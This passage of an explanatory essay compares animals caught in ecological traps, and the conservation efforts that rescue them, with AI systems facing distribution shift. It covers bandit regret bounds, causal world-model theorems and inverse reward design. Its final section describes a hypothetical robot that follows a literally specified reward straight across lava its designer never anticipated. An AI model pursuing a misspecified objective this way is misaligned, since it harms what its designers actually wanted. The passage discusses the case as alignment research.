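When green patches become rarer, the bound is higher than the bird's actual error rate, because it is only an upper limit. When managers spray, the bird's rule misjudges 40% of all patches. No other rule based on leaf color does better across both environments, so λ rises from 0 to 40%.

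Developers can estimate *D* from *unlabeled data*, which are inputs without outcomes. They train a program to tell old inputs from new ones, and the worse it does, the smaller *D* is likely to be. But they can't determine λ from unlabeled data, however much they have. The leaves look the same whether the spray killed the insects in 80% of the green patches or in none, so someone would have to count the insects to find out.

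Roughly, covariate shift raises *D* and concept shift raises λ. Which one rises can depend on what the agent observes. In the earlier example with look-alike sites, an agent that can smell can use one rule before and after the change, so λ stays small and the odorless sites raise *D*. λ rises for an agent that can't smell, because no single rule works well both before and after.

Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the most relevant case. This is sensible for their language tasks, because a noun in a news story is usually still a noun in an email. But in a trap caused by a fall in quality, λ is the term that matters.

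A few outcomes from the new environment help a lot. Suppose a learner minimizes a weighted average of its errors on new and old data, with weight α on the new. Ben-David and colleagues show that this average differs from the true error in the new environment by at most (1 − α)(*D* + λ), apart from sampling error. Using only new data removes this gap, but a few examples give a noisy estimate of the error. When they classified the sentiment of texts, the best weights did better than using only old data, using only new data, or weighting both equally.

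### How much change a learner can keep up with

An agent that sees the outcomes of its choices can keep learning. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) work out how well such an agent can do if the environment changes as it learns. In their model, the agent chooses one of *K* options in each of *T* rounds and sees only that option's reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

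Their measure of loss is *dynamic regret*, the difference between the average reward of the best option in each round and that of the option the agent chose, summed over all rounds. A common alternative compares the agent with the best single option in hindsight, which can hide a trap. For example, suppose option A gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 500 rounds and 0 in each of the next 500, while option B does the reverse. An agent that always chooses A gets a total of 500, the same as the best single option, so its regret is zero by that standard, but its dynamic regret is 500.

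The *variation budget*, *V*, limits the total change in rewards. The change between one round and the next is measured as the largest change in any option's average reward, and the sum of these changes cannot exceed *V*. The swap between A and B uses 1 unit of the budget, as would ten changes of 0.1.

Besbes and colleagues prove that in the worst case every method loses at least a constant times

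(*KV*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3),

and they give a method that comes close to this limit. With two options and 1,000 rounds, and ignoring the constant, the formula gives the following losses.

| Variation budget *V* | Loss | Share of the largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 13% |
| 125 | 630 | 63% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 100% |

With a budget of 500, the formula guarantees nothing useful, because no agent can lose more than 1,000 in 1,000 rounds. If the rewards never changed, the loss would be on the order of √*T*, or about 32.

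A fixed choice has no such protection, even when *V* is 1. Over a million rounds with a single swap halfway, the agent that always chose A would still lose half of what it could have earned, while a good learner would lose about 12,600, or 1.3%, according to the formula. But if the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, a learner's average loss per round does not shrink toward zero either.

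The exponents come from the time it takes to detect a small difference. Divide the 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100. In each block, one option has an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.5, and a coin toss at the start of the block decides which option is better. These changes fit within a budget of 1. If the agent tries each option 50 times, chance typically shifts the difference between the two observed averages by about 0.1, so the agent can't reliably tell which option is better before the next toss. It therefore keeps losing some fraction of 0.1 per round on average, which adds up to the same fraction of 100 over all the rounds. A larger difference would be easier to detect, while a smaller one would reduce the loss from choosing the worse option. A larger budget allows more frequent tosses, which give the agent less time to detect a difference, so the differences can be larger and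 still be hard to detect.

The learner also has to decide how many past observations to use, because a small number gives noisy estimates and a large number includes some from before the environment changed. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that a learner can achieve the best possible rate by starting afresh at regular intervals, using only recent observations, or giving older ones less weight. Such methods are harder to tune if nobody knows *V* in advance. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) simulated that case, and one of its methods lost much less than a method that used only recent observations.

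All of this assumes that the agent gets feedback and survives to use it. As *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* points out, frogs often leave a pond after laying their eggs, so they may never find out that it dried up. Feedback also comes too late when a choice arises only once in a lifetime or a mistake is fatal. It can also be one-sided. A mail filter that blocks every message from a new supplier never gets feedback showing that the invoices were real.

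### What an agent has to know to get it right the first time

When feedback would come too late, an agent has to predict what a change will do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it does well across a wide enough set of shifts in that environment. A *causal model* describes which things influence which others, and how strongly. It predicts the effects of interventions, which correlations alone may not reveal.

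Sprayed forests may have more insects than unsprayed ones because managers spray where insects are numerous. A program that based its predictions only on this correlation would predict that spraying another forest would increase the number of insects there.

The proof finds the point at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose a program decides whether to release captive-bred birds into a forest. Releasing them is worth +10 if the forest has insects and −20 if it doesn't, and keeping them is worth 0. Insects survive spraying with a probability of 0.4, so releasing birds into a sprayed forest is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8.

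Now tell the program that managers will spray with probability *q* and otherwise stock the forest with insects. Releasing the birds is worth

−8*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 18*q*,

so a perfect program releases them as long as *q* is below 0.56. Someone who knows the payoffs and sees the program switch at 0.56 can work back to the −8, and from there to the 0.4. The program may contain no line about insects surviving spray, but its choices give the number away.

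A program that acted as if the probability were 0.5 would switch at 0.67 and release birds at a loss whenever *q* was between 0.56 and 0.67. Limiting how far the program can fall short of the best choice therefore limits how wrong its implied probability can be. If the shortfall is never more than 2, the switching point implies a probability between 0.25 and 0.5, and if it is never more than 0.2, the range narrows to between 0.39 and 0.41. Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this, in which the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to the agent's regret once the regret is small. They recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for other variables, working backward from the outcome to its causes.

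A "wide enough" range of changes includes changes to every variable that affects the outcome, even those the agent can't observe, and every random mixture of such changes. The agent also has to cope with losing some of its inputs. Coping with one particular change proves much less. The CoinRun agents that trained with a few moved coins learned to go for the coin, but this doesn't show that they understood their world in general. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still have to know part of the causal model.

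The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment, which excludes most robots and game-playing programs. Richens and Everitt say this condition mainly simplifies the proof, while *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls it "pretty major". *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on extending the result to decisions that affect the environment.

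One objection in the post is that the theorem assumes the agent is told what changed, whereas real agents have to detect changes themselves. Richens and Everitt anticipate this, arguing that being told about a change can only make the task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge. That defends the theorem, but it also means that in practice an agent may need more than a causal model. A bird that understood insecticide perfectly would still settle in a sprayed forest if it couldn't tell that the forest had been sprayed. The framework in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* addresses this by having the agent track its uncertainty about both its situation and which environment it is in.

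The post also objects to the term "world model", because the theorem is about behavior and doesn't show that the agent consults a separate model inside itself. This matters to anyone hoping to find such a model in the agent's weights, but it matters less for whether the agent will act well.

Unlike the results on learning, this theorem allows the agent's rule to stay fixed. An agent with a fixed rule can adapt to a change if it observes what has changed and the rule already accounts for the consequences. So the hatchling's rule doesn't fail simply because it never changes.

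Causal knowledge also doesn't give an agent the right goal. Richens and Everitt measure regret against a given standard of success, and they prove that an agent could use the same causal model to do well by other standards, including wrong ones.

### Newer theorems about world models

Several results from 2025 and 2026 concern agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of many-step goals must have learned to predict what its actions lead to. If it achieves goals of up to 51 steps at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, an observer can use its choices to estimate the chance that an action leads to a given outcome. When the true chance is 50%, the estimate is within about 11 percentage points. An agent whose goals concern only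 the next step need not have learned to make such predictions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average, not on every goal. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) finds that competence on a fixed range of tasks implies a partial world model.

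These theorems give little reassurance about traps. A model that assumes an unchanging environment can be accurate at first and then go out of date, and an agent that relies on it may fail even though it acts competently on the model. Richens and colleagues also show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. If two things always change together, an agent can predict the results of its own actions without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once someone else interferes with one of them. They conclude that some learning during use is unavoidable where no agent can feasibly learn a good enough model in advance.

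Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will track a distinction its tasks never test. One such distinction for the CoinRun agent was between the coin and the end of the level.

Outsiders face a similar limit when they try to predict an agent from its past behavior. The 2025 paper *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers an agent that learns its environment has changed but not exactly how. It constructs two models that fit the same observed data but give opposite extremes for how strongly the agent will prefer one action to another.

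### When evolution favors flexibility

Evolving populations face the same problem. Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, simulated populations of 5,000 animals whose insulation had to match the temperature. They varied how quickly the temperature went up and down and how well a cue, such as day length, predicted it. They ran each combination 100 times for 50,000 generations and nearly always got the same result.

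| How fast temperature changes | How well the cue predicts it | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | No cue needed | Fixed insulation that suits the temperature |
| Within a lifetime | Well | Insulation that adjusts throughout life |
| Over several lifetimes | Well | Insulation set once, early in life |
| Within a lifetime | Poorly | Medium insulation, whatever the cue |
| Over a few lifetimes | Poorly | Some offspring with heavy insulation, some with light |
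| Over very many lifetimes | Poorly | Insulation that changes genetically, a little behind the temperature |

*Plasticity* means that an individual adjusts its traits in response to a cue. Plasticity itself reduces fitness in the simulation, as it often does in nature, so it evolves only where the cue is reliable enough for the benefits to outweigh that loss. *Bet-hedging* means accepting less than the best result in some conditions to avoid disaster in others, either by having average traits or by producing varied offspring.

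Bet-hedging can win because growth multiplies from year to year, so one terrible year can cancel several good ones. Suppose warm and cold years are equally common and unpredictable. An animal with light insulation leaves 3 offspring in a warm year and 0.2 in a cold one, an average of 1.6. One with medium insulation leaves 1.2 in either. After one year of each kind, the light lineage has shrunk to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original size, while the medium lineage has grown to 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times. If animals with heavy insulation leave 0.2 offspring in a warm year and 3 in a cold one, a parent that produces half light and half heavy offspring does better still, because its lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 every year, or 2.56 over two years.

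A Nevada butterfly that laid some of her eggs on *Collinsia* would have been hedging in this way.

Populations in the simulation coped with quite large changes when the same strategy still suited them, but often collapsed after a small change that required a different one. In one set of runs, the animals adjusted their insulation throughout life, and the researchers lowered the cue's predictive value from 0.3 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The populations started shrinking at once, and most died out. Flexibility still carried a penalty, and the cue the animals followed was no longer reliable enough to make up for it. To recover, they needed changes in almost every gene in the model, and a shrinking population produces fewer useful mutations. In a few runs, the right mutations arose in time and the population recovered.

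Even a change that makes the environment more predictable can be dangerous. When cues became reliable, populations that had evolved to ignore them went extinct more often than populations that had evolved with reliable cues. This is because switching from a fixed strategy to a flexible one also takes several genetic changes at once. Botero and colleagues expect slow-breeding species to be more vulnerable because they recover more slowly and produce fewer mutations.

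This is a model of a single trait, and real species may have easier routes from one strategy to another. But other models also contain tipping points. AlphaGalileo's *Environmental change may lead to a sudden collapse of species' ranges* describes work by biomathematician Jitka Polechová, who found that adaptation can suddenly fail even when the environment changes gradually. *Ecological limits to evolutionary rescue* reviews models in which a population lags a certain distance behind a changing environment and dies out if it can't sustain itself that far behind.

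The simulated animals that adjusted their insulation were plastic, but they still followed a fixed rule. The rule took a cue as its input, so it could be no more reliable than the cue. A bet-hedger can't be misled by a cue it ignores, but it has hedged only against conditions its ancestors met.

### Two worlds that look the same

All of these results have to get around the same difficulty, which is that a good site and a bad one can look identical to the agent. Suppose accepting the site is worth +10 in a good world and −20 in a bad one, and refusing is worth 0 in both. An agent that accepts with probability *p* falls short of the best choice by an average of 10(1 − *p*) in the good world and 20*p* in the bad one. The larger of these shortfalls is smallest when the agent accepts a third of the time. It then falls about 6.7 short in either world, and no rule does better in both.

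Three things can help an agent when the two worlds look the same to it. First, limits on how the world can change may make the bad world impossible or rare. The adaptation bound relies on such a limit when it assumes a small λ, and so does the minimax regret training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, whose guarantee covers only the kinds of levels that developers can create. Second, feedback may let the agent tell the two worlds apart after a few tries. Third, the agent may be able to tell them apart if it has causal knowledge and some sign of what has changed.

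Each of these can fall short on its own. Feedback helps little when the world changes faster than the agent can learn, as with the variation budget of 500, and an agent that can't detect the change gets little use from causal knowledge.

A hatchling on a lit beach has none of the three. People can put a lamp anywhere, the hatchling crawls to the sea only once, and its rule doesn't distinguish a lamp from the glow over the sea.

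## How trapped animals have been rescued

A *rescue* is anything that ends the harm a trap does. People can change the cue that attracts the animals, such as by dimming the lamps on a lit beach where turtles hatch. They can also improve what happens to animals that follow the cue, or keep them away from the trap. The animals themselves can change by learning or evolving, although a hatchling can't learn to escape a lit beach.

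### Changing the cue

Male giant jewel beetles that tried to mate with beer bottles escaped this trap when the manufacturer changed the bottles' design. Robertson and Blumstein explain that the males look for mates that are large, reddish brown and bumpy. The short brown bottles had a ring of bumps around the base, and males mobbed them while ignoring fertile females nearby. Once the bumps were gone, the males went back to the females.

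Solar panels, like asphalt, attract mayflies and other water insects because they polarize the light they reflect. In 2010 Gábor Horváth and colleagues divided the panels' dark surface with white lines that do not polarize light. This made panels up to 26 times less attractive to insects, according to SolarQuotes' *Make Sure Your Solar Isn’t An Insect Magnet*. The lines also covered some of the working surface, which lowered the panel's performance by about 1.8%, according to a summary on the Czech site Enviweb. The researchers measured how many insects the panels attracted, but not how many eggs the insects lost.

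Anti-reflective coatings, which manufacturers use to increase a solar panel's output, also make the panel less attractive to insects, though Robertson and Blumstein describe this effect as weaker. Fritz, Horváth and colleagues (2020), in *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution*, report better results with newer coatings. A coating that protects insects would be much easier to sell if it raised the panel's output than if it lowered it.

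Florida has been changing the lights behind its turtle beaches since the early 2000s. Its wildlife commission recommends lamps that emit longer wavelengths, which turtles see poorly or not at all, and fixtures that keep light low and pointed at the ground. More than 80 coastal municipalities have adopted its recommendations, and the main power company has refitted over 1,000 street lights. Robertson and Blumstein credit "these and other conservation efforts" with a 100-fold increase in green turtle nests.

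Better lighting probably explains little of that increase. Green turtles usually take more than 20 years to mature, so very few hatchlings saved by better lighting in the early 2000s could have been nesting by 2014, when Witherington and colleagues published their review. Darker beaches may have attracted more adult females, because bright light also deters them from coming ashore. But the number of hatchlings that reach the sea is a better test of the lighting program. McNally and colleagues still found hatchlings going astray at 36% of nests on one stretch of coast. The local rules vary in strength, and some have loopholes.

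Another approach is to leave the trap in place and make the alternative more attractive. Street lamps on bridges draw insects away from the river, and they lay their eggs on the road instead. Lamps at the foot of the bridge keep the insects near the water, where their eggs can survive.

### Improving the outcome

African penguins are in a trap whose cue nobody can easily change. In *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap*, Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues (2017) tracked young penguins after they left their colonies. The birds headed for cold water rich in chlorophyll, the green pigment in plankton, because such water used to have plenty of sardines and anchovies. The water is still cold and rich in chlorophyll, but fishing and climate change have left few fish in it. Peek reported in *Scientific American* that about 80% of the young birds were dying.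 According to a summary by Climate Signals, the researchers used models to estimate that the breeding population was about half of what it would have been if the birds had used unaffected waters.

People can leave more fish in the ocean for trapped penguins, though they can't change its temperature to send the penguins elsewhere. South Africa tested leaving more fish at two pairs of islands between 2008 and 2015. In some years the government banned sardine and anchovy fishing within 20 kilometers of one island in a pair while allowing it around the other. Sherley, Barham and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian inference reveals positive but subtle effects of experimental fishery closures*, compared penguin chicks in years with and without the bans. They later found a coding error, so the chick figures below come from Sherley, Barham and colleagues (2021), in *Correction to ‘Bayesian inference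 reveals positive but subtle effects’*.

At the two western islands, the share of chicks that survived until they could leave the nest rose from about 73% in open years to about 81% in closed years. A chick's daily risk of dying fell by about a third. Body condition, a measure of weight for size, changed less consistently. It improved by 48% at Robben Island but showed no clear change at Dassen Island. At the two eastern islands, it improved at one and worsened by a similar amount at the other. Those two islands were closed in different years, so differences in fish numbers from year to year would produce this pattern even if closures did nothing there.

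Better chick survival did little to slow the population's decline. In the researchers' model, the two western colonies shrank by 19.5% a year without closures. With closures, the rate was 19.0% at Dassen and 18.3% at Robben. The two islands had 3,356 breeding pairs in 2015, and the model projected an average of 385 pairs in 2025 without closures and 422 with them. Robertson and Blumstein compare the gain of about 1% a year with a decline of 5.6% a year since 1978, but that decline is for South Africa as a whole, and the colonies in the experiment were declining much faster.

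The closures had such a small effect partly because they protected the water where parents catch fish for their chicks, while the trap catches young penguins after they leave the nest. A well-fed chick may be more likely to survive its first year, but it still swims to waters with few fish. The model also used an assumed adult death rate of about a quarter each year. Sherley and colleagues note that survival after leaving the nest may depend more on conditions across the whole region, and they recommend measures such as catch quotas alongside the closures.

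*The conservation status and population decline of the African penguin* lists oil spills, habitat destruction, disturbance and predators as threats to the penguins, in addition to a lack of fish, and reports that a government plan from 2013 failed to halt the decline. The number of breeding pairs fell from 15,187 in 2018 to an estimated 8,750 at the end of 2023, or about 10% a year, according to BirdLife South Africa's *High Court victory for the Critically Endangered African Penguin* (2025).

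The closures are now much firmer than they were during the experiment. GroundUp's *Court limits fishing to protect African Penguins* reports that BirdLife South Africa and another conservation group sued the government over its earlier closures, which they called "biologically meaningless". They settled with the fishing industry, and a court made the agreement binding on March 18, 2025. It bans sardine and anchovy boats year-round from zones around six colonies for ten years, with a scientific review after six years. Penguins first breed at four to six years old, so an earlier review would have missed most of the effect on breeding numbers. The settlement has some gaps. For example, boats shorter than 26 meters can still fish in part of the penguins' feeding area around Dyer Island.

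In 2026 a virus killed sardines along much of the South African coast. By August, researchers had found penguins losing weight at three of seven colonies but thought it was too early to draw conclusions (Yeld 2026, *South Africa*). Sardine fishing stopped when the catch rules expired on October 31, and four conservation groups wanted the fishery to stay closed until scientists had surveyed the remaining fish (Bega 2026, *Sardine fishing in South Africa on hold after mass mortality*). The government allowed limited fishing again from November 5. Its models projected only a modest difference in the amount of sardine between a full ban and catching the rest of the year's quota.

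A ban on fishing boats can't protect sardines from a virus, though the harm to penguins from the sardine deaths is in dispute. Coetzee (2026), in *Response to sardine mortality must be grounded in science and evidence*, argues that the evidence doesn't establish widespread starvation. On November 12, the South African Government said it had received no reports of effects on animals that eat sardines.

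*Critically endangered African penguin numbers rise at South African breeding colony* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that a June 2026 census at Boulders Beach in Cape Town counted 790 breeding pairs, up from 698 the year before. But Boulders is not one of the six colonies covered by the settlement, and the count came before the sardines died.

Improving the outcome worked much better for the large blue butterfly in Britain. Singer and Parmesan recount that a disease killed many of the rabbits that kept the grass short. The taller grass cooled the ground, and the butterfly died out. People later reintroduced it successfully, and restoring the grazing was essential. Cooler ground may also have killed the butterflies at Schneider's Meadow. Other butterflies recolonized the meadow after the grass thinned out by itself. A few grazing animals can restore a meadow, but the penguins' food supply is harder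 to restore because it moves around a large part of an ocean.

### Keeping animals away

People can also leave a trap unchanged and keep animals away from it. Some endangered bark beetles lay their eggs in logs that loggers leave in the forest, and the young die when the logs reach the sawmill. Robertson and Blumstein cite an estimate that moving the logs to central storage, away from the beetles, would raise the beetles' reproductive success by 5% to 23%.

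Another suggestion is to put nets over some fishponds to keep out red-necked grebes, water birds that can raise few young there. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy* (Kloskowski, 2021) describes how this trap works in eastern Poland. Farmers stock some ponds with newly hatched carp and others with year-old carp. In spring, the ponds with year-old carp have enough small fish for adult grebes. By the time the chicks hatch, these carp are too big for them to swallow and have reduced the supply of insects and amphibians. In the ponds with newly hatched carp, the fish are tiny in spring but a good size for chicks later. The grebes show little or no preference between the two kinds of pond, so this is an equal-preference trap.

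Nets would probably help these grebes because some good ponds stand empty every year, so birds kept off a bad pond would have somewhere better to go. But farmers often change which fish they keep in a pond, so the nets would have to be moved to match.

Blocking access to traps can conflict with ordinary conservation, which connects patches of habitat so that animals can move between them. Robertson and Blumstein recommend fewer connections to patches that are traps. This fits Hale and colleagues' finding that animals that travel farther often suffer more from traps.

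### Teaching animals to avoid a trap

Cane toads are a trap for Australian predators that eat frogs. People brought the toads to Australia in 1935 to control sugar cane pests, and the toads have since spread over more than 1.2 million square kilometers. Their poison kills many predators that try to eat them. Yellow-spotted monitors (large lizards) declined by more than 90% in places the toads invaded, according to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*. Some populations of freshwater crocodiles fell by more than 70%.

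Such an animal can't learn from its first large toad if the toad kills it, so conservationists train it beforehand with food that only makes it sick. In *conditioned taste aversion*, an animal eats something, feels sick, and avoids that food afterward. Many animals learn this quickly because it often saved their ancestors from poison. In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (2024), Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues removed the poison from dead toads and added a chemical that causes nausea. Working with Indigenous rangers, they put out 2,395 of these baits in four gorge systems in northwestern Australia and monitored them with cameras.

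The wild crocodiles soon avoided the toad baits but kept eating chicken baits, so they had learned to avoid toads in particular rather than baits in general.

Getting the lesson to the right animals is harder in the wild than in a laboratory. For *Taking the bait*, Aiyer, Bell and colleagues (2022) built several kinds of bait station and tested them over the water and at its edge, looking for ones that crocodiles and monitors would use but other animals wouldn't. An animal doesn't benefit from the program unless it finds a bait before it meets a large toad.

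Northern quolls, which are cat-sized marsupials, can also learn to avoid toads without human help. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* mentions that they can survive eating a small toad and then avoid large ones as well. This works only because the quoll treats small and large toads as the same kind of food. If it learned to avoid only small toads, it could still be killed by eating a large one.

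The lace monitor, another large lizard, has coped better than the yellow-spotted monitor. Its numbers also fell when toads arrived, but *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* reports that it is common in some places where toads have lived for decades. Its survival alone doesn't show how it coped. Lace monitors may have learned or evolved to avoid toads, or they may eat fewer of them because they often eat small mammals and dead animals.

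### When learning cannot work

To learn to escape a trap, an animal has to notice the cue, respond to it, experience the result and then change its behavior. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* uses these steps to explain why animals that are capable of learning often don't learn to escape.

The process fails when a mistake is fatal, when an animal makes the choice only once, or when it never sees the result. An animal may also experience the result but be unable to connect it with what it did. For example, a bird that falls ill days after meeting a sick one has little reason to connect its illness with the meeting.

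A harder case is an animal that has good reason to ignore bad results. Suppose one feeding ground has provided food on nine days out of ten, and another has provided much larger catches but only on three days out of ten. Three empty days in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand tries at the first ground, but about a third of the time at the second. An animal at the first should therefore quickly suspect a change, while an animal at the second could keep returning for weeks after the food had disappeared for good, as if it were merely unlucky. Animals persist longer with a choice that has only sometimes been rewarded, which psychologists call the *partial reinforcement effect*.

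Learning can also lead animals into a trap. Gannets have learned to follow fishing boats because the crews throw unwanted fish overboard. These fish are an easy meal for the adults but poor food for their chicks. Each trip rewards the parent, so experience strengthens a habit that harms the chicks.

Even accurate learning can fail if the environment keeps changing. Kloskowski recorded 93 decisions by marked grebes about whether to return to a pond the next year. After nesting on a bad pond, they moved in 33 of 40 cases, and 25 of those moves were to a pond that had been good that year. After nesting on a good pond, they stayed in 41 of 53 cases. They often inspected a new pond the season before they moved there. This strategy would make sense on a natural lake, where food supplies tend to be similar from one year to the next.

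The share of fishponds whose stock changed between years ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the place and year. If good and bad ponds are equally likely to change, a pond that was good last year has an 80% chance of being good this year when 20% of ponds change, and no chance when all of them change. In the second case, the grebes would do better to return to ponds where they failed the year before. They had learned which ponds were good, but last year's success had become an unreliable cue.

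### Evolving a way out

A population can also escape if some of its members already behave differently or can survive the trap. *Evolutionary rescue* occurs when a population that would otherwise have died out recovers by adapting. The biologists Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt modeled this process in 1995. After a sudden change, most animals are poorly suited to their environment and the population shrinks, but the better-suited animals make up a growing share of it. If they become common soon enough, the population starts to grow again. Otherwise it becomes so small that a bad winter or another chance event can wipe it out.

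A much simpler model shows what determines whether the population survives. Suppose each resistant animal leaves an average of 1.2 animals in the next generation, while each vulnerable animal leaves fewer than one.

| Starting population | Resistant at the start | Left by each vulnerable animal | Lowest number | Generations until full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 44 | 26 |
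| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 71 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 157 | 26 |

If only one animal in a population of 1,000 is resistant, the population falls to seven and would probably die out in practice, because that one animal might never breed. A population of 10,000 with the same share of resistant animals has ten of them and a much better chance of surviving.

In the last row, people make the trap less harmful without ending it. Resistant animals take 12 generations instead of six to become the majority, because selection against the others is weaker, but the population never falls below 157. Robertson and Blumstein similarly argue that managers should first reduce a trap's effect on population size, which may give animals time to learn or evolve.

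Red-bellied black snakes in Australia appear to have adapted to cane toads in this way. Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, compared snakes from areas with and without toads. Snakes from areas with toads tolerated more of the poison and were less willing to eat toads. Experience during a snake's lifetime doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the researchers could not teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toads, and repeated small doses of poison did not make snakes more tolerant. The change took fewer than 23 snake generations. This is good evidence that the snakes evolved, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have died out, as evolutionary rescue requires.

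### Comparing the routes

| What changes | How soon it can help | What people need to know | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue | Immediately, wherever people change it | Which cue attracts the animals | New sources of the same cue |
| The outcome | Within a season, but often years for the population | What is harming the animals | People stop, or a new threat appears |
| Access | Immediately | Where the trap is | The trap moves |
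| The animal, by learning | After one or a few bad experiences | How to make the lesson safe and noticeable | A new generation, or another change |
| The animal, by evolution | Usually after many generations | Nothing, if it happens unaided | Another change |

Changing the cue requires the most careful diagnosis because animals may respond to things that people can't see. Someone who didn't know about polarized light might try to keep insects off a solar panel by painting the frame or putting out repellent. Blocking access requires less understanding. A forester can protect the beetles' young by moving the logs, without knowing whether the beetles found the wood by sight or smell.

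People also need to check that the animals have a better option. If every pond were bad for grebes, nets would leave them with nowhere to breed, and only better ponds would help. Ending an equal-preference trap usually helps a population less than ending a severe one. When money is limited, Robertson and Blumstein would therefore give low priority to traps that barely affect a population's growth. They recommend testing each remedy in the field and tracking both the animals' choices and their survival.

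A new bottle design can free beetles without upkeep, as long as nobody brings back the bumps. Training has to reach each new generation, unless the young learn the lesson from small toads or other animals. Improving the outcome can require permanent work. Singer and Parmesan point out that many European grassland butterflies long ago came to depend on grazing and haymaking. The large blue will probably need somebody to keep the grass short for as long as it lives in Britain.

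## Keeping AI behavior beneficial when its environment changes

Unlike biologists trying to help an animal, engineers can build an AI system to treat its objective as uncertain, have it ask for help, retrain it or switch it off. Each of these measures works against only some changes in the environment.

### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and interpret that evidence in light of the environment the designer had in mind. A robot that instead takes its reward as a complete statement of what people want has no reason to be careful around things the designer never considered.

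In their main example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that favors short routes and penalizes grass. She would also want the robot to avoid lava, but she doesn't think there might be any. When the robot later meets lava, it drives straight through because its reward doesn't penalize lava.

The reward for a route is a weighted sum of the route's features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let *w̃* be the weights that the designer wrote and *w*\* the weights that express what she really wants, which the robot doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the environment they have in mind, *M*:

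P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × *w*\* · φ̃).

Here φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes that a robot following *w̃* would take in *M*, and β for how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *w*\*:

P(*w*\* | *w̃*, *M*) ∝ P(*w̃* | *w*\*, *M*) × P(*w*\*).

The designer's map has no lava, so the true weight on lava doesn't affect the value of any route on it. The designer would therefore be equally likely to choose the same reward whatever that weight was. The robot can infer a good deal from its reward about the true weights on dirt and grass, but nothing about the weight on lava.

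Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 points and each square crossed subtracts 1 point. The direct route crosses five squares, one of them lava, and a detour crosses nine squares of dirt. The robot considers three equally likely values for crossing lava.

| Extra value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 5 | 11 |
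| 0 | 15 | 11 |
| +10 | 25 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | 5 | 11 |

A robot that maximizes the average takes the direct route, just as it would if it were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the detour. But this robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. If the strange square were gold, worth +10, the robot would miss out on 14 points by taking the detour.

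The worst case also depends on what the robot compares each option with, since the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. If the robot compares every option with its starting position, it tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Of the several reference points the researchers tried, the average features of routes on the training map worked best. They attribute this to the test maps being similar to the training map.

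In another test, two sensors agreed about every square on the training map. On the test map, some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its reward literally went to these squares, while one that used inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed. The second robot would also have done well in the earlier example with look-alike sites, where the cue and the smell had always occurred together, because it would have chosen only sites that had both.

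In the hardest test, the robot had no direct way to identify lava. It saw each square as 50 numbers, and the designer's reward came from a program fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still drove onto lava less often than the literal one. Both did much worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the software could mistake lava for the target.

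These were small grid worlds with simple rewards, and the method works only if the possible rewards it covers include one close to the true reward. But unlike minimax regret training, it doesn't require a training level with lava in it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots to eventually use their uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer compare possible rewards. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds a preference for actions whose reward varies little across the plausible objectives.

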